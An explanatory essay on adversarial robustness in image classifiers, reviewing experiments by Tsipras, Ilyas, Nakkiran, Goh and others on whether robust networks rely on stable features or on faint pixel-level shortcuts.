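# What robustness tests show about whether a model has learned stable features or pixel-level shortcuts

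## What is the argument from robustness to learned features?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture as a grid of numbers and returns a label such as "cat" or "container ship". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations. A computer tunes the adjustable constants in these operations, called weights, on labelled example pictures. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep its answer when someone makes small changes to a picture that are chosen to cause an error. Engineers first wanted this property for security, but researchers now also use it as evidence about what a network has learned. They argue that a classifier that withstands such changes must rely on stable properties of the object, because one that relied on faint, incidental pixel patterns would have failed.

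### Why accuracy cannot tell two classifiers apart

Suppose that two classifiers sort photographs of cats and dogs, and each labels about 95% of a test set correctly. One responds to the outline of the head and ears, and the other to a grid pattern too faint to see. In nearly all the cat pictures, the grid raises some pixel values and lowers others by two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Nearly all the dog pictures carry the same grid with the raised and lowered values swapped. A camera or a compression program could leave such a trace. The test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, so they carry the grid too, and testing on more pictures from that collection would not tell the two classifiers apart.

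A small deliberate change to the image separates the two classifiers. Changing each pixel value by four steps turns the cat grid into the dog grid, so the grid classifier labels the image "dog", though nobody looking at the picture would notice a difference. The outline classifier still labels it "cat", because four steps per pixel cannot change the outline of a cat's head into a dog's.

The example is artificial, but the experiments described in the next section have led many researchers to think that real networks resemble the grid classifier to some degree. In their survey of the field, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) suggest thinking of people and networks as two accurate classifiers that use different information in the same pictures.

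### Features, shortcuts and perturbations

A feature is a function of the input whose value a model can use to predict the label. The outline of the ears and the faint grid are both features. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) gives "cat ears" and "human face" as examples. A robust feature stays predictive under every perturbation in a stated set, while a non-robust feature is predictive but stops being so under at least one of them. Writers have often used these two terms loosely, as Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues complained in 2020, so this section keeps to these definitions.

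Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. A shortcut feature is one that predicts the label in the training data but stops predicting it when conditions change. A pixel-level shortcut consists of local or faint pixel statistics rather than an object's parts or shape.

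A feature can be both robust and a shortcut. If the training pictures show cows mostly on grass, the green background is a shortcut, because it misleads the classifier about a cow on a beach. It is also a robust feature, because no change of a few intensity levels per pixel removes the green. An invariant feature, by contrast, keeps the same value under changes that don't affect what the object is, such as changes in lighting, viewpoint or background.

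An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen by search to make a model err. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such perturbations for neural networks in 2013, and Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy took up the subject again in 2014. "Small" needs a measure. The perturbation set contains the changes that an attacker may make, usually all those whose size is at most a budget ε, and two measures of size are common:

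- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value.
- The ℓ2 norm is the overall length of the change, which one gets by squaring the change to every value, adding the squares and taking the square root.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, the most common budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026). Pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so on the original scale of 0 to 255 this budget allows a change of up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. A value of 128 may become anything from 120 to 136. Each picture has 3,072 values (three colours for each pixel), and the attacker may change all of them at once. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the combined size of the changes. With a budget of 0.314, the attacker can change every value by about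 1.4 steps, or a single value by 80.

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model labels correctly under every perturbation within the attacker's budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the pictures the model still labels correctly. As Salvatore and colleagues point out, the resulting figure is an upper bound, since a better attack might succeed where these failed. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for one robust network, a ResNet-101, that labels 71.0% of unaltered pictures correctly. With a budget of 4/255, its accuracy is 46.5% under a 100-step attack and 42.2% under AutoAttack, a stronger, standard battery of attacks.

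The usual way to make a network robust is adversarial training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small, the loss being a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the correct label y. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst picture within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ Δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

Here x is a training picture, Δ is the perturbation set, δ is one perturbation in it, and E is the average over the training data. The computer solves the inner problem first. With the weights fixed, it changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, brings the perturbation back into Δ if it has left the set, and repeats this a few times. Then it adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures and moves on to the next batch. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate that, because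 every step includes this search, the method can take up to fifty times as much computation as standard training.

### Three things that can look clean

People offer two kinds of evidence. One is robust accuracy, and the other is visual evidence that something the network produces looks like the object rather than noise. Writers use the word "clean" for three quite different things the network produces.

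An input gradient gives the rate at which the loss would change with each pixel value in a photograph. Plotted as an image, it shows where the model is most sensitive to small changes to that photograph.

To make an optimised image, one starts from a photograph or random noise and follows such gradients for many steps, changing the pixels until the model assigns high confidence to a chosen class. The total change is far larger than any perturbation allowed in training, and the question is whether the result looks to a person like that class.

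*Towards Defending against Adversarial Examples* describes an image-to-image network meant to undo attacks. An encoder extracts features that attacked and unattacked pictures share, and a decoder rebuilds the natural picture from them. Training reduces the pixel-by-pixel difference between the decoder's output and the natural picture. Because this training directly rewards a clean output, such an output is weaker evidence about a classifier's features than a clean gradient, which adversarial training does not explicitly reward.

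### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The model's loss stays small under every perturbation in the set Δ.
2. A model whose loss stays small under every perturbation in Δ has learned internal representations that are invariant to those perturbations.
3. People are invariant to the same perturbations, because researchers chose Δ to contain only changes that people overlook.
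4. So the model's representations agree better with human vision than those of a standard model, one trained on unaltered pictures.
5. The input gradients and optimised images of robust models look like the objects concerned, as one would expect if step 4 were true.
6. So the robust model recognises objects by stable features and does not rely on pixel-level shortcuts.

The clearest source for steps 1 to 4 is *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* by Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018). They wrote that a model with small loss across the set "will necessarily have learned representations that are invariant to such perturbations". Because people should be invariant to these perturbations by design, they concluded that robust models will be more aligned with human vision than standard ones. Step 5 comes from their pictures of gradients and optimised images. Two years later, Ortiz-Jiménez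 and colleagues repeated the reasoning almost word for word, writing that such a network "must therefore learn representations that are invariant to such perturbations". They also came close to step 6 by describing adversarial training as a filter that removes non-robust features and so forces the network to learn robust ones. The idea is still current in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, which calls robust features stable and "more anatomically meaningful" than non-robust ones.

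Both older papers are more cautious than the bare argument. Tsipras and colleagues called their gradient experiments "only exploratory", and their conclusion only compares robust models with standard ones. A robust model may well be closer to human vision than a standard one and still be far from it, so the comparison is enough to support step 4 but not step 6. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues noted that the claims about human alignment rested mostly on looking at visualisations. They knew of no formal validation, and said it would require extensive experiments with human subjects. Researchers have since run some, which a later section covers.

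### The argument outside the journals

*Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, makes this argument for a wider audience, citing two experiments. In the first, Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a robust classifier of handwritten digits and then attacked it with growing ℓ2 budgets. Its accuracy held up until the budget reached about 4, when the attack was making changes a reader would recognise, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to leave a 7 or a 4. In the second, Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo attacked robust classifiers of photographs with ℓ2 budgets of up to 30; two ordinary photographs are typically about 130 apart. The altered pictures also changed human viewers' judgements, while random changes of the same size did not. The post takes this as a sign that the robust models come close to seeing the same animals that people see. It presents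 the results only as a clue, and a footnote notes that Madry's models remained open to some other attacks and that some of the perturbations still contained meaningless pixel artefacts.

The argument can seem stronger than it is because one passage in the post defines robustness differently from how laboratories measure it. The passage calls a classifier robust if any perturbation that changes its output would also change a person's answer. Agreement with people follows directly from that definition. But as the post notes, no program can check whether a classifier meets it, because a program can only search for pictures with high loss, and a person has to judge whether they still look normal. Laboratories measure robust accuracy at a fixed ε, which does not establish robustness in the human-relative sense without further work.

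One commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objected that adversarial training may only make a network give less weight to certain features, without removing the underlying difference from human vision. The commenter added that the method works only if someone specifies in advance what an attacker may do, and that it assumes every picture within a certain distance of a labelled one deserves the same label. Another commenter replied that networks rely less on fine pixel detail as they grow, citing a very large one that goes by shape over texture 87% of the time, compared with 96% for people. A later comment in the same exchange said, without giving evidence, that adversarial examples "definitely still exist" for such networks. If that is right, a network can prefer shape without being robust, so a test for one is a poor substitute for a test of the other.

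### Two steps that need testing

Step 2 infers stable internal features from stable predictions, which does not logically follow. A network can be viewed as two stages, one that computes features from the picture and one that uses those features to choose a label. For example, the score for "cat" might be the sum of two features, which both have the value 3 on an unaltered photograph. If a perturbation changes them to 10 and −4, the sum is still 6, so the prediction and the loss stay the same even though both features changed. A defender of step 2 can answer that such cancellation would have to work for every perturbation of a great many pictures, and that training would more easily find stable features. That may be true, but checking it requires looking inside trained networks.

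Step 1 is also only partly true of real models. The most robust of the four main networks that Reznik and colleagues tested, a Swin-L, labels 79.7% of unaltered pictures correctly and 62.3% under AutoAttack. An attack within the budget therefore changes the answer for more than a fifth of the pictures it gets right. A failed attack also does not prove that no harmful perturbation exists, because some models just make the attacker's gradients useless, a defect known as gradient masking.

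The other doubtful move is between steps 4 and 6, where the argument goes from invariance to small pixel changes to stability in general. When people call a model's vision sound, they mean that its features are invariant to lighting, viewpoint and background, and changes in these are very large as the test measures them. Dimming a photograph evenly by 20 steps is barely noticeable, yet it is two and a half times a budget of 8/255. Moving a black cat a few pixels along a white wall changes some pixel values by 200 steps or more. Reznik and colleagues state that adversarial training constrains predictions only very close to natural images and gives no direct guidance about where category boundaries should lie farther away. Tsipras and colleagues knew that the choice of perturbation set matters, and mentioned rotations, shifts and smooth distortions as alternatives to the ℓp budgets they used.

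Robustness might still spread further than the training requires. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues report that adversarial training can reshape a classifier far outside the perturbation budget, but also that robustness to one kind of perturbation may not bring robustness to another, even when the two differ only in the norm. Any spread therefore has to be measured separately for each kind of change. For example, a classifier that labels cows by the grass behind them can keep its answer under every perturbation of eight steps per pixel, but it will still mislabel a cow on a beach.

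## Do ordinary image classifiers use patterns that people cannot see?

The argument from robustness matters only if ordinary classifiers rely on faint pixel patterns rather than visible features such as the outline of the ears. Researchers have tested for this by filtering out either the parts of a picture that people notice or the parts they miss. They have also built training sets in which only the faint patterns match the labels.

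### Filtering pictures by frequency

A picture is the sum of many wave patterns. Low-frequency waves make up its broad, gradual changes, such as a bright sky above a dark field, and high-frequency waves make up the fine detail that changes from one pixel to the next. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave, so a researcher can delete some waves and add the rest together. Natural photographs have most of their strength in the low and middle frequencies, and people can usually still recognise the object without the high frequencies.

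Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, used such filters to study why networks that do so well on test pictures still fail under tiny perturbations. They suspected that training and test pictures share superficial regularities, much like the grid in the cat and dog pictures. They applied two filters to the CIFAR-10 pictures. A low-pass filter kept only the lowest frequencies, a little over a third of the total. A random filter deleted about one frequency in ten, the same ones in every picture. Jo and Bengio thought the objects stayed easy to recognise, but they supported this only with sample pictures and did not test human viewers.

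Jo and Bengio trained a 200-layer network on ordinary pictures, and it mislabelled 5.22% of the unfiltered test pictures, 11.26% of the randomly filtered ones and 23.37% of the low-pass ones. The same kind of network trained on low-pass pictures mislabelled only 7.07% of low-pass test pictures and 6.35% of unfiltered ones. The low frequencies therefore hold nearly all the information the task requires, so missing information cannot explain the first network's errors on low-pass pictures. Depth made little difference, since a 92-layer network mislabelled 25.75% of the low-pass pictures. Training on all three kinds of picture together closed most of the gap, but Jo and Bengio doubted that this taught the network any higher-level concept, and they thought some other alteration might open a new gap.

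This is good evidence that networks depend on image statistics that people hardly notice, but weaker evidence that they classify images using the high frequencies. Filtering also leaves faint artefacts, which might cause a network to misclassify images if it was not trained on images containing them.

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, tested whether high frequencies are enough to classify a picture. They trained and tested networks on filtered versions of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With only high frequencies left, the pictures looked almost blank, and the researchers had to rescale the pixel values to make what remained visible. Networks still labelled about 50% of them correctly, where guessing would give 0.1%. With only low frequencies left, the pictures looked like globs of colour, and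 accuracy was above 30%. The experiment shows that the nearly invisible part of a photograph contains a lot of information about its class. A network trained on complete photographs might ignore that part, however, because it would have other information to learn from.

To examine networks trained on complete pictures, Yin and colleagues added one wave at a time to CIFAR-10 test pictures, each with an ℓ2 norm of 4, and recorded the error rate for each frequency. The standard network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. On ImageNet, some waves of this kind pushed error rates above 90% while leaving the pictures recognisable. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, applied the Fourier transform to input gradients and found that the frequencies a model responds to depend on the dataset, the training method and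 the network design.

A network can be sensitive to a pattern without using it to classify images. For example, adding fine stripes to a picture of a cat may change the network's answer, even though stripes never helped it tell cats from dogs. A pattern's frequency also doesn't determine its robustness. A strong high-frequency pattern can survive a perturbation of a few steps per pixel, while a faint low-frequency one may not. Testing whether networks use fragile patterns therefore requires a definition of those patterns that doesn't depend on frequency, and an experiment in which using them helps the network classify images.

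### Defining useful and robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supplied both. They considered two classes, with the label y equal to +1 or −1, and scaled each feature f so that its value f(x) has mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. Their definitions put numbers on the terms from the previous section:

- A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ. In other words, it correlates with the label.
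- A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if E[ min over δ ∈ Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ. It still correlates with the label after an attacker has chosen the worst perturbation for each picture.
- A feature is useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

In the cat and dog example from the previous section, let y be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and let the grid feature be +1 for a picture with the cat grid and −1 for one with the dog grid. If the grid matches the label in 95% of the pictures, its usefulness is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. An attacker who may change each pixel value by four steps can give every picture the wrong grid, which lowers the average to −1. An outline feature that also matches the label in 95% of the pictures scores 0.90 both before and after the attack. Because the definition takes an average over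 pictures, a robust feature may still fail on some of them.

In this framework, a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and takes the sign of the sum. Standard training selects features only for their usefulness in predicting the label, so it does not favor the outline over the grid. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that ordinary networks are so easy to fool because they learn whatever features predict the label, including fragile ones.

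### Removing the fragile features from the training pictures

If that is right, a network trained in the ordinary way on pictures without useful fragile features should be robust. Ilyas and colleagues could not delete such features directly, so they used a robust network as a filter. They first trained this network on CIFAR-10 by adversarial training, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, which is about 2.3 steps per pixel value if the attacker spreads it evenly. They treated the numbers in the network's last layer before the output as the features it uses.

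They then rebuilt the training set one picture at a time. For a picture of a frog, for example, they picked another training picture at random, perhaps a ship. They adjusted the ship's pixels over 1,000 steps until the robust network's list of numbers for it came close to its list for the frog, then labeled the result "frog". Any patterns the robust network ignores should still come from the ship. Because they picked the ship at random, those patterns don't help predict the label.

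As a control, they repeated the whole procedure with a standard network as the filter. They trained new networks on both sets in the standard way and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test pictures, with these results:

| How the network was trained | Unaltered pictures | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, original pictures | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
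| Adversarial training, original pictures | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard training, pictures rebuilt with the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard training, pictures rebuilt with the standard network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The two rebuilt sets differ only in the network used as the filter, and only the set made with the robust network gave the new network much robustness. Ilyas and colleagues got the same results when the new network had a different design from the filter, so the rebuilt pictures did not just encode the filter's weights. They concluded that vulnerability comes at least partly from the data and is not an unavoidable result of standard training.

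The effect is modest, though. At the larger budget, networks trained on the rebuilt pictures keep less than a third of the 70.90% accuracy that adversarial training gives. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the experiment with AutoAttack and measured 18.93% at the same ℓ2 budget, not far below the original figure, and 12.37% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Much of this robustness depended on the usual random flipping and cropping of the training pictures. Without these steps, robust accuracy at the ℓ2 budget fell to 8.24%. Li, Wang and colleagues concluded that the data cannot be the only source of vulnerability. The experiment does support the weaker claim that removing some features from the pictures makes a network less fragile.

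### Training on labels that look wrong

A more direct test gives a network only fragile features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose a target class, and added a perturbation with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 that made a standard network output the target. They then changed the picture's label to the target. A picture that clearly shows a cat might now be labeled "ship", and only the perturbation connects it with ships.

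They chose the targets in two ways. In the random-target set, each picture got a class at random, so the visible object says almost nothing about the new label. In the shifted set, every picture moved to the next class in the list, so that all cats became "deer" and all dogs became "frog". They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on untouched pictures with the correct labels. They ran the same experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad ones such as dog, bird and insect, with a budget of 3. The accuracies were:

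| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network trained on labels that looked wrong to any human still classified well over half of the ordinary CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, whereas guessing would give 10%. The result also held on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, where the networks reached 55% accuracy after training on the random-target set and 44% after training on the shifted set.

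The shifted set is the stricter test because its visible features are paired with the wrong labels. Cat shapes always have the label "deer" in training, so a network that relied on shapes would call the test cats deer and score close to zero. The network gave the correct label to 43.7% of the test pictures and the shifted label to only 16.2%. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with a robust network instead, the result reversed, and the new network gave the correct label to 5.8% and the shifted label to 65.5%. So the perturbations that fool a standard network contain real information about the target class, and a new network can learn it even when the shapes match a different class.

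How strongly a network prefers the faint patterns depends on the settings. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, ran the shifted experiment with larger perturbations and a smaller network. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the new network gave the correct label to 23.7% of the test pictures and the shifted label to 40.4%, so it relied on the visible object more often than on the perturbation. With an ℓ2 budget of 2.5, the figures were 33.2% and 27.3%, so it relied on the perturbation more often. The network learned something from the perturbations in both cases, but networks do not always prefer fragile features to visible ones.

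### Could the visible features have leaked in?

In August 2019, the online journal *Distill* published several comments on the paper, including Nakkiran's article, together with replies from the original team. In another of the comments, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Gabriel Goh (2019) pointed out that a perturbation towards "ship" may also make a picture very slightly more ship-like in robust ways. In the random-target set, the visible objects no longer predict the label, so even a faint trace of this kind could be enough for a model to learn from.

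A small attack can make even a robust feature weakly predictive of random labels. Suppose a feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can move it by 0.1. The feature is robust because the attack never changes its sign. Suppose we then label the pictures at random and use the attack to push each one towards its label. The pictures labelled "cat" are half cats, at 1.1, and half dogs, at −0.9, so their average is 0.1. For the pictures labelled "dog", the average is −0.1. A network can lower its loss a little by giving this feature a small positive weight, and on ordinary test pictures the same weight separates cats from dogs perfectly.

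Goh measured the leak with ten features from a robust linear model of CIFAR-10. Because the features are linear, he could prove they were robust instead of relying on attacks. A linear classifier trained on only these features from the random-target set reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test pictures. When trained on the shifted set instead, it reached 6.81%, which is below chance, as expected if the robust features in that set are associated with the wrong class.

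Goh compared his 23.5% with a total of 88%, but 88% matches the Restricted ImageNet result. His features and test images came from CIFAR-10, for which Ilyas and colleagues reported 63.3%. Leakage may therefore explain more of the random-target result than his comparison suggests. Goh also called 23.5% a weak lower bound and expected that non-linear features might raise it, so the leakage may be larger than he measured.

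In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted the objection and said it was one of their main reasons for building the shifted set. Goh agreed that the results on the shifted set are better supported. If only one number from the paper is cited, 43.7% is therefore a better choice than the higher 63.3%.

In another comment, Goh raised a problem with the definition of a useful non-robust feature. The sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one may meet the definition, although only its robust part is useful. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that their definition allows this but argued that their experiment rules it out as an explanation. If networks used only such mixtures, the attack would flip the useless part and leave the useful part unchanged. The useful part would then be paired with the wrong label in the shifted set, and the new network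 would fail on the test pictures, but it did not fail.

### Fragile networks without fragile features

Nakkiran mainly objects to the reverse inference. Even if some perturbations work by changing useful patterns, others may only exploit faults in a network, in which case we can learn little about what the network has learned from the fact that someone can fool it.

To show this, he searched for perturbations that fool one network and no other. He trained a target network and ten more of the same design from different random starting points. At each step, he changed the pixels to push the target network towards the wrong class while keeping the ten others on the right one. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the target network 98.6% of the time, but made a newly trained network predict the same wrong class only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary perturbations, the figures were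 99.6% and 52.1%.

Then he built a shifted training set from his special perturbations. A new network trained on it gave the correct label to only 2.5% of the test pictures and the shifted label to 75.9%. It had learned to match the visible objects with the shifted labels and had learned nothing from the perturbations. The difference fits a result from Ilyas and colleagues, who had trained five network designs on their shifted set. The designs that scored best on the ordinary test pictures were also the ones that perturbations from the original network fooled most often. Perturbations that carry over from one network to another seem to contain class information that perturbations working on only a single network lack.

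Nakkiran's second example has no hidden patterns to learn. Each picture is all black or all white, with pixel values near −1 or +1 and a little random noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. The only useful feature is overall brightness, and a simple linear classifier that uses it withstands changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 such pictures until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including nearly all the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 was then enough to flip the network's answer on almost every test picture. When he stopped training before the network had memorised the wrong labels, it was robust.

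Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had not meant to claim that all adversarial perturbations work through useful features. They had wanted to refute the view that perturbations exploit only quirks of the network, which implies that better training methods would make the problem disappear. The networks trained on their relabelled sets labelled ordinary pictures correctly, which they could not have done if they had been trained only on quirks. Nakkiran did not dispute this, and he concluded that both kinds of perturbation exist.

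A network can fail a robustness test because of overfitting, so a failure does not prove that it relies on faint patterns in the data. A gain in robustness also does not prove that the network has stopped using such patterns, because the gain may come from fixing a fault like the one seen with the black and white pictures.

Nakkiran also called the formal definition vacuous, noting that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. For example, one could take the outline feature and reverse its value on every altered picture that would never occur naturally. The new feature would be just as useful but completely fragile, so any dataset with useful features also has fragile useful ones. The interesting claim is therefore that networks actually learn such features and that separately trained networks learn similar ones. This claim needs experimental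 evidence, which the experiments with the shifted set provide.

Eric Wallace proposed a different explanation in the same exchange. The labels in the relabelled sets are the original network's answers, so a new network might learn to copy the original from enough of them, however odd the pictures. Engstrom and colleagues replied that networks with different designs cannot copy each other's weights, and that copying features is what they claim happens. They also pointed to Nakkiran's special set, where the labels also match the original network's answers but the new network did not come to behave like the original. Consistent answers are therefore not enough, and the perturbations must contain something that other networks can learn.

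### Hidden patterns and learning without labels

Li and colleagues accepted that fragile features help a network trained on labels, but they questioned whether this makes the features useful in any wider sense. A meaningless mark in the corner of every ship picture would also help such a network. They reasoned that properly useful features should serve several ways of learning, and they tried three methods that train a network without labels:

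- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove added noise.

They tested the two sets of rebuilt pictures from the filtering experiment, one made with a robust network and the other with a standard network, but not the relabelled sets. They trained a network on each set with each of four methods (the three above and ordinary training with labels), then fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's internal values and measured its accuracy on the ordinary test pictures. They divided this accuracy by the accuracy the same method reaches after training on the original pictures, and took the lowest of the four ratios as the score. On CIFAR-10, the robust features scored 0.791 and the non-robust ones 0.307.

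Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they started from other kinds of network. Non-robust features taken from a network trained by contrastive learning gave a new network 60.02% accuracy when it also learned by contrastive learning, but 18.71% with ordinary labelled training and 10.09% with masked image modelling. Perturbations also carried over well between different designs trained on labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning.

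Part of the low score may come from how the pictures were made. Each picture rebuilt with a standard network still looks mostly like the randomly chosen picture it started from. If the label is "frog" and the picture looks like a ship, a method that never uses the label will mainly learn to represent the ship, leaving the linear classifier fitted afterwards with little information about frogs. Contrastive learning also alters its training pictures heavily, which may wipe out faint patterns. The patterns may therefore still contain real information about frogs, even though the low score shows that these methods do not pick them up.

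Li and colleagues use "shortcut" to mean a feature that fails when the learning method changes, rather than when the pictures change. Their result does not conflict with the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that classifiers trained on labels learn patterns that people cannot see.

### Medical pictures and changed conditions

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* extends the relabelling experiment to medicine and adds a test under changed conditions. The researchers used five sets from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical pictures including X-rays, CT scans and tissue samples. They trained a standard network on each set, then took the pictures it labelled correctly and perturbed each one towards a random target class, with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They then trained a new network on the perturbed pictures, using the target classes as labels. They reported balanced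 accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

On PathMNIST, a set of tissue samples, the new network reached 59.24% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays, it reached 81.62%, where guessing would give 50%. The main experiment uses only random targets, so Goh's objection fully applies. Some of this accuracy may come from robust features that leaked into the perturbations, and without a shifted set we can't tell how much.

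The researchers also trained robust networks and compared them with the standard ones. The standard networks were more accurate on unaltered test pictures, by 88.55% to 76.08% on PathMNIST and by 82.90% to 72.60% on OctMNIST, a set of retinal scans. When the test pictures were altered with changes such as blurring, noise, compression and lower contrast, the robust networks did better. They scored 45.78% on PathMNIST and 60.90% on OctMNIST, compared with 24.89% and 27.72% for the standard networks. The networks trained only on relabelled pictures generally lost accuracy in much the same way as the standard ones.

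We would expect this if standard networks rely partly on pixel-level shortcuts. The comparison is not conclusive, because adversarial training changes a network in other ways besides discouraging fragile features. The altered pictures were also artificial, and the researchers wanted a test on data from independent sources. On PneumoniaMNIST, the robust network had no advantage under the altered conditions, and the network trained only on relabelled X-rays still performed well there.

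## Why would training against perturbations remove fragile features?

Unlike standard training, adversarial training includes the attacker's changes in the loss, and in simple cases one can calculate exactly how this affects each feature's weight. The calculations support the idea that adversarial training filters out fragile features. Research on how networks store features suggests another explanation, that robustness depends partly on how much the stored features overlap.

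### One strong feature and ten thousand weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues invented a classification task simple enough to solve on paper. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature, x₁, equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. Let d be 10,000 and η be 0.03.

A single weak feature is almost useless, because its sign matches the label only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 keeps the mean at 0.03y but cuts the standard deviation by a factor of 100, to 0.01. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero on the correct side, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features and ignores the strong one is therefore more accurate than one that uses the strong feature alone.

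An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak feature by 0.06 against the label, which is small compared with the noise in each feature. The average then has mean −0.03y, and the averaging classifier is right only 0.13% of the time. The same attacker can only reduce the strong feature from 1 to 0.94, so its sign doesn't change and a classifier that uses it keeps its 95% accuracy.

No classifier can have both the high accuracy and the robustness. An attacked example with label +1 and a correct strong feature has a strong feature of +1 and weak features with mean −0.03, exactly like an unaltered example with label −1 and a wrong strong feature. A classifier can't distinguish the two, so labeling one correctly means labeling the other incorrectly. The strong feature is correct in 95% of the attacked data and wrong in 5% of the unaltered data. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy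 can be wrong on at most a fifth of that 5%, so under attack it can be right on only about a fifth of the 95%, or 19%. More generally, Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with error rate δ on unaltered examples has a robust accuracy of at most 19δ in this task.

### Why the weak features lose their weight

Let wᵢ be the weight that a linear classifier gives to feature xᵢ. Multiplying the weighted sum of the features by y gives the margin, which is positive when the answer is correct. Training lowers the loss by raising the margin. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can reduce the margin by ε|wᵢ| through each feature, so a feature with a positive weight contributes, on average,

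wᵢ · ( E[ y · xᵢ ] − ε )

For a weak feature, this is w(0.03 − 0.06) = −0.03w. A positive weight therefore lowers the average attacked margin, so adversarial training does best with a weight of zero. For the strong feature, the average of y · x₁ is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so the contribution is w(0.90 − 0.06) = 0.84w. Standard training has no ε term, so each weak feature contributes +0.03w, and 10,000 of them together outweigh the strong feature.

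Tsipras and colleagues proved this result for a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier. Their proof requires the weak features to have slightly larger means, at least 0.04 when there are 10,000 of them. Standard training then gives more than 99% accuracy on unaltered examples and less than 1% under attack, while adversarial training gives 95% on both. With a mean of 0.03, switching from the weak features to the strong one lowers standard accuracy by about 4.9 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by nearly 95 points.

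To look for the same pattern in real pictures, they trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s, using each pixel as a feature. The classifier trained in the standard way gave weight even to pixels that hardly correlated with the label. The one trained adversarially, with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.2, gave no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a threshold that depended on ε. They then used standard training on only the few most strongly correlated pixels, and the resulting classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. This supports their explanation well, because the classifier became robust without being trained on any attacked pictures.

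Deep networks also lose accuracy when they become robust. On CIFAR-10, a standard network labelled 92.20% of the unaltered test pictures correctly. Tsipras and colleagues compared it with networks trained against three ℓ∞ budgets:

| Budget | Robust network, unaltered pictures | Robust network, attacked pictures | Standard network, attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
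| 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
| 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

The simple task predicts this kind of accuracy loss, but the loss doesn't prove that the networks dropped useful features. Another possible explanation is that robust training needs more data than standard training. Dropping a fragile feature also doesn't always reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-feature example in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Standard training still finds a fragile classifier there because the fragile feature also predicts the label.

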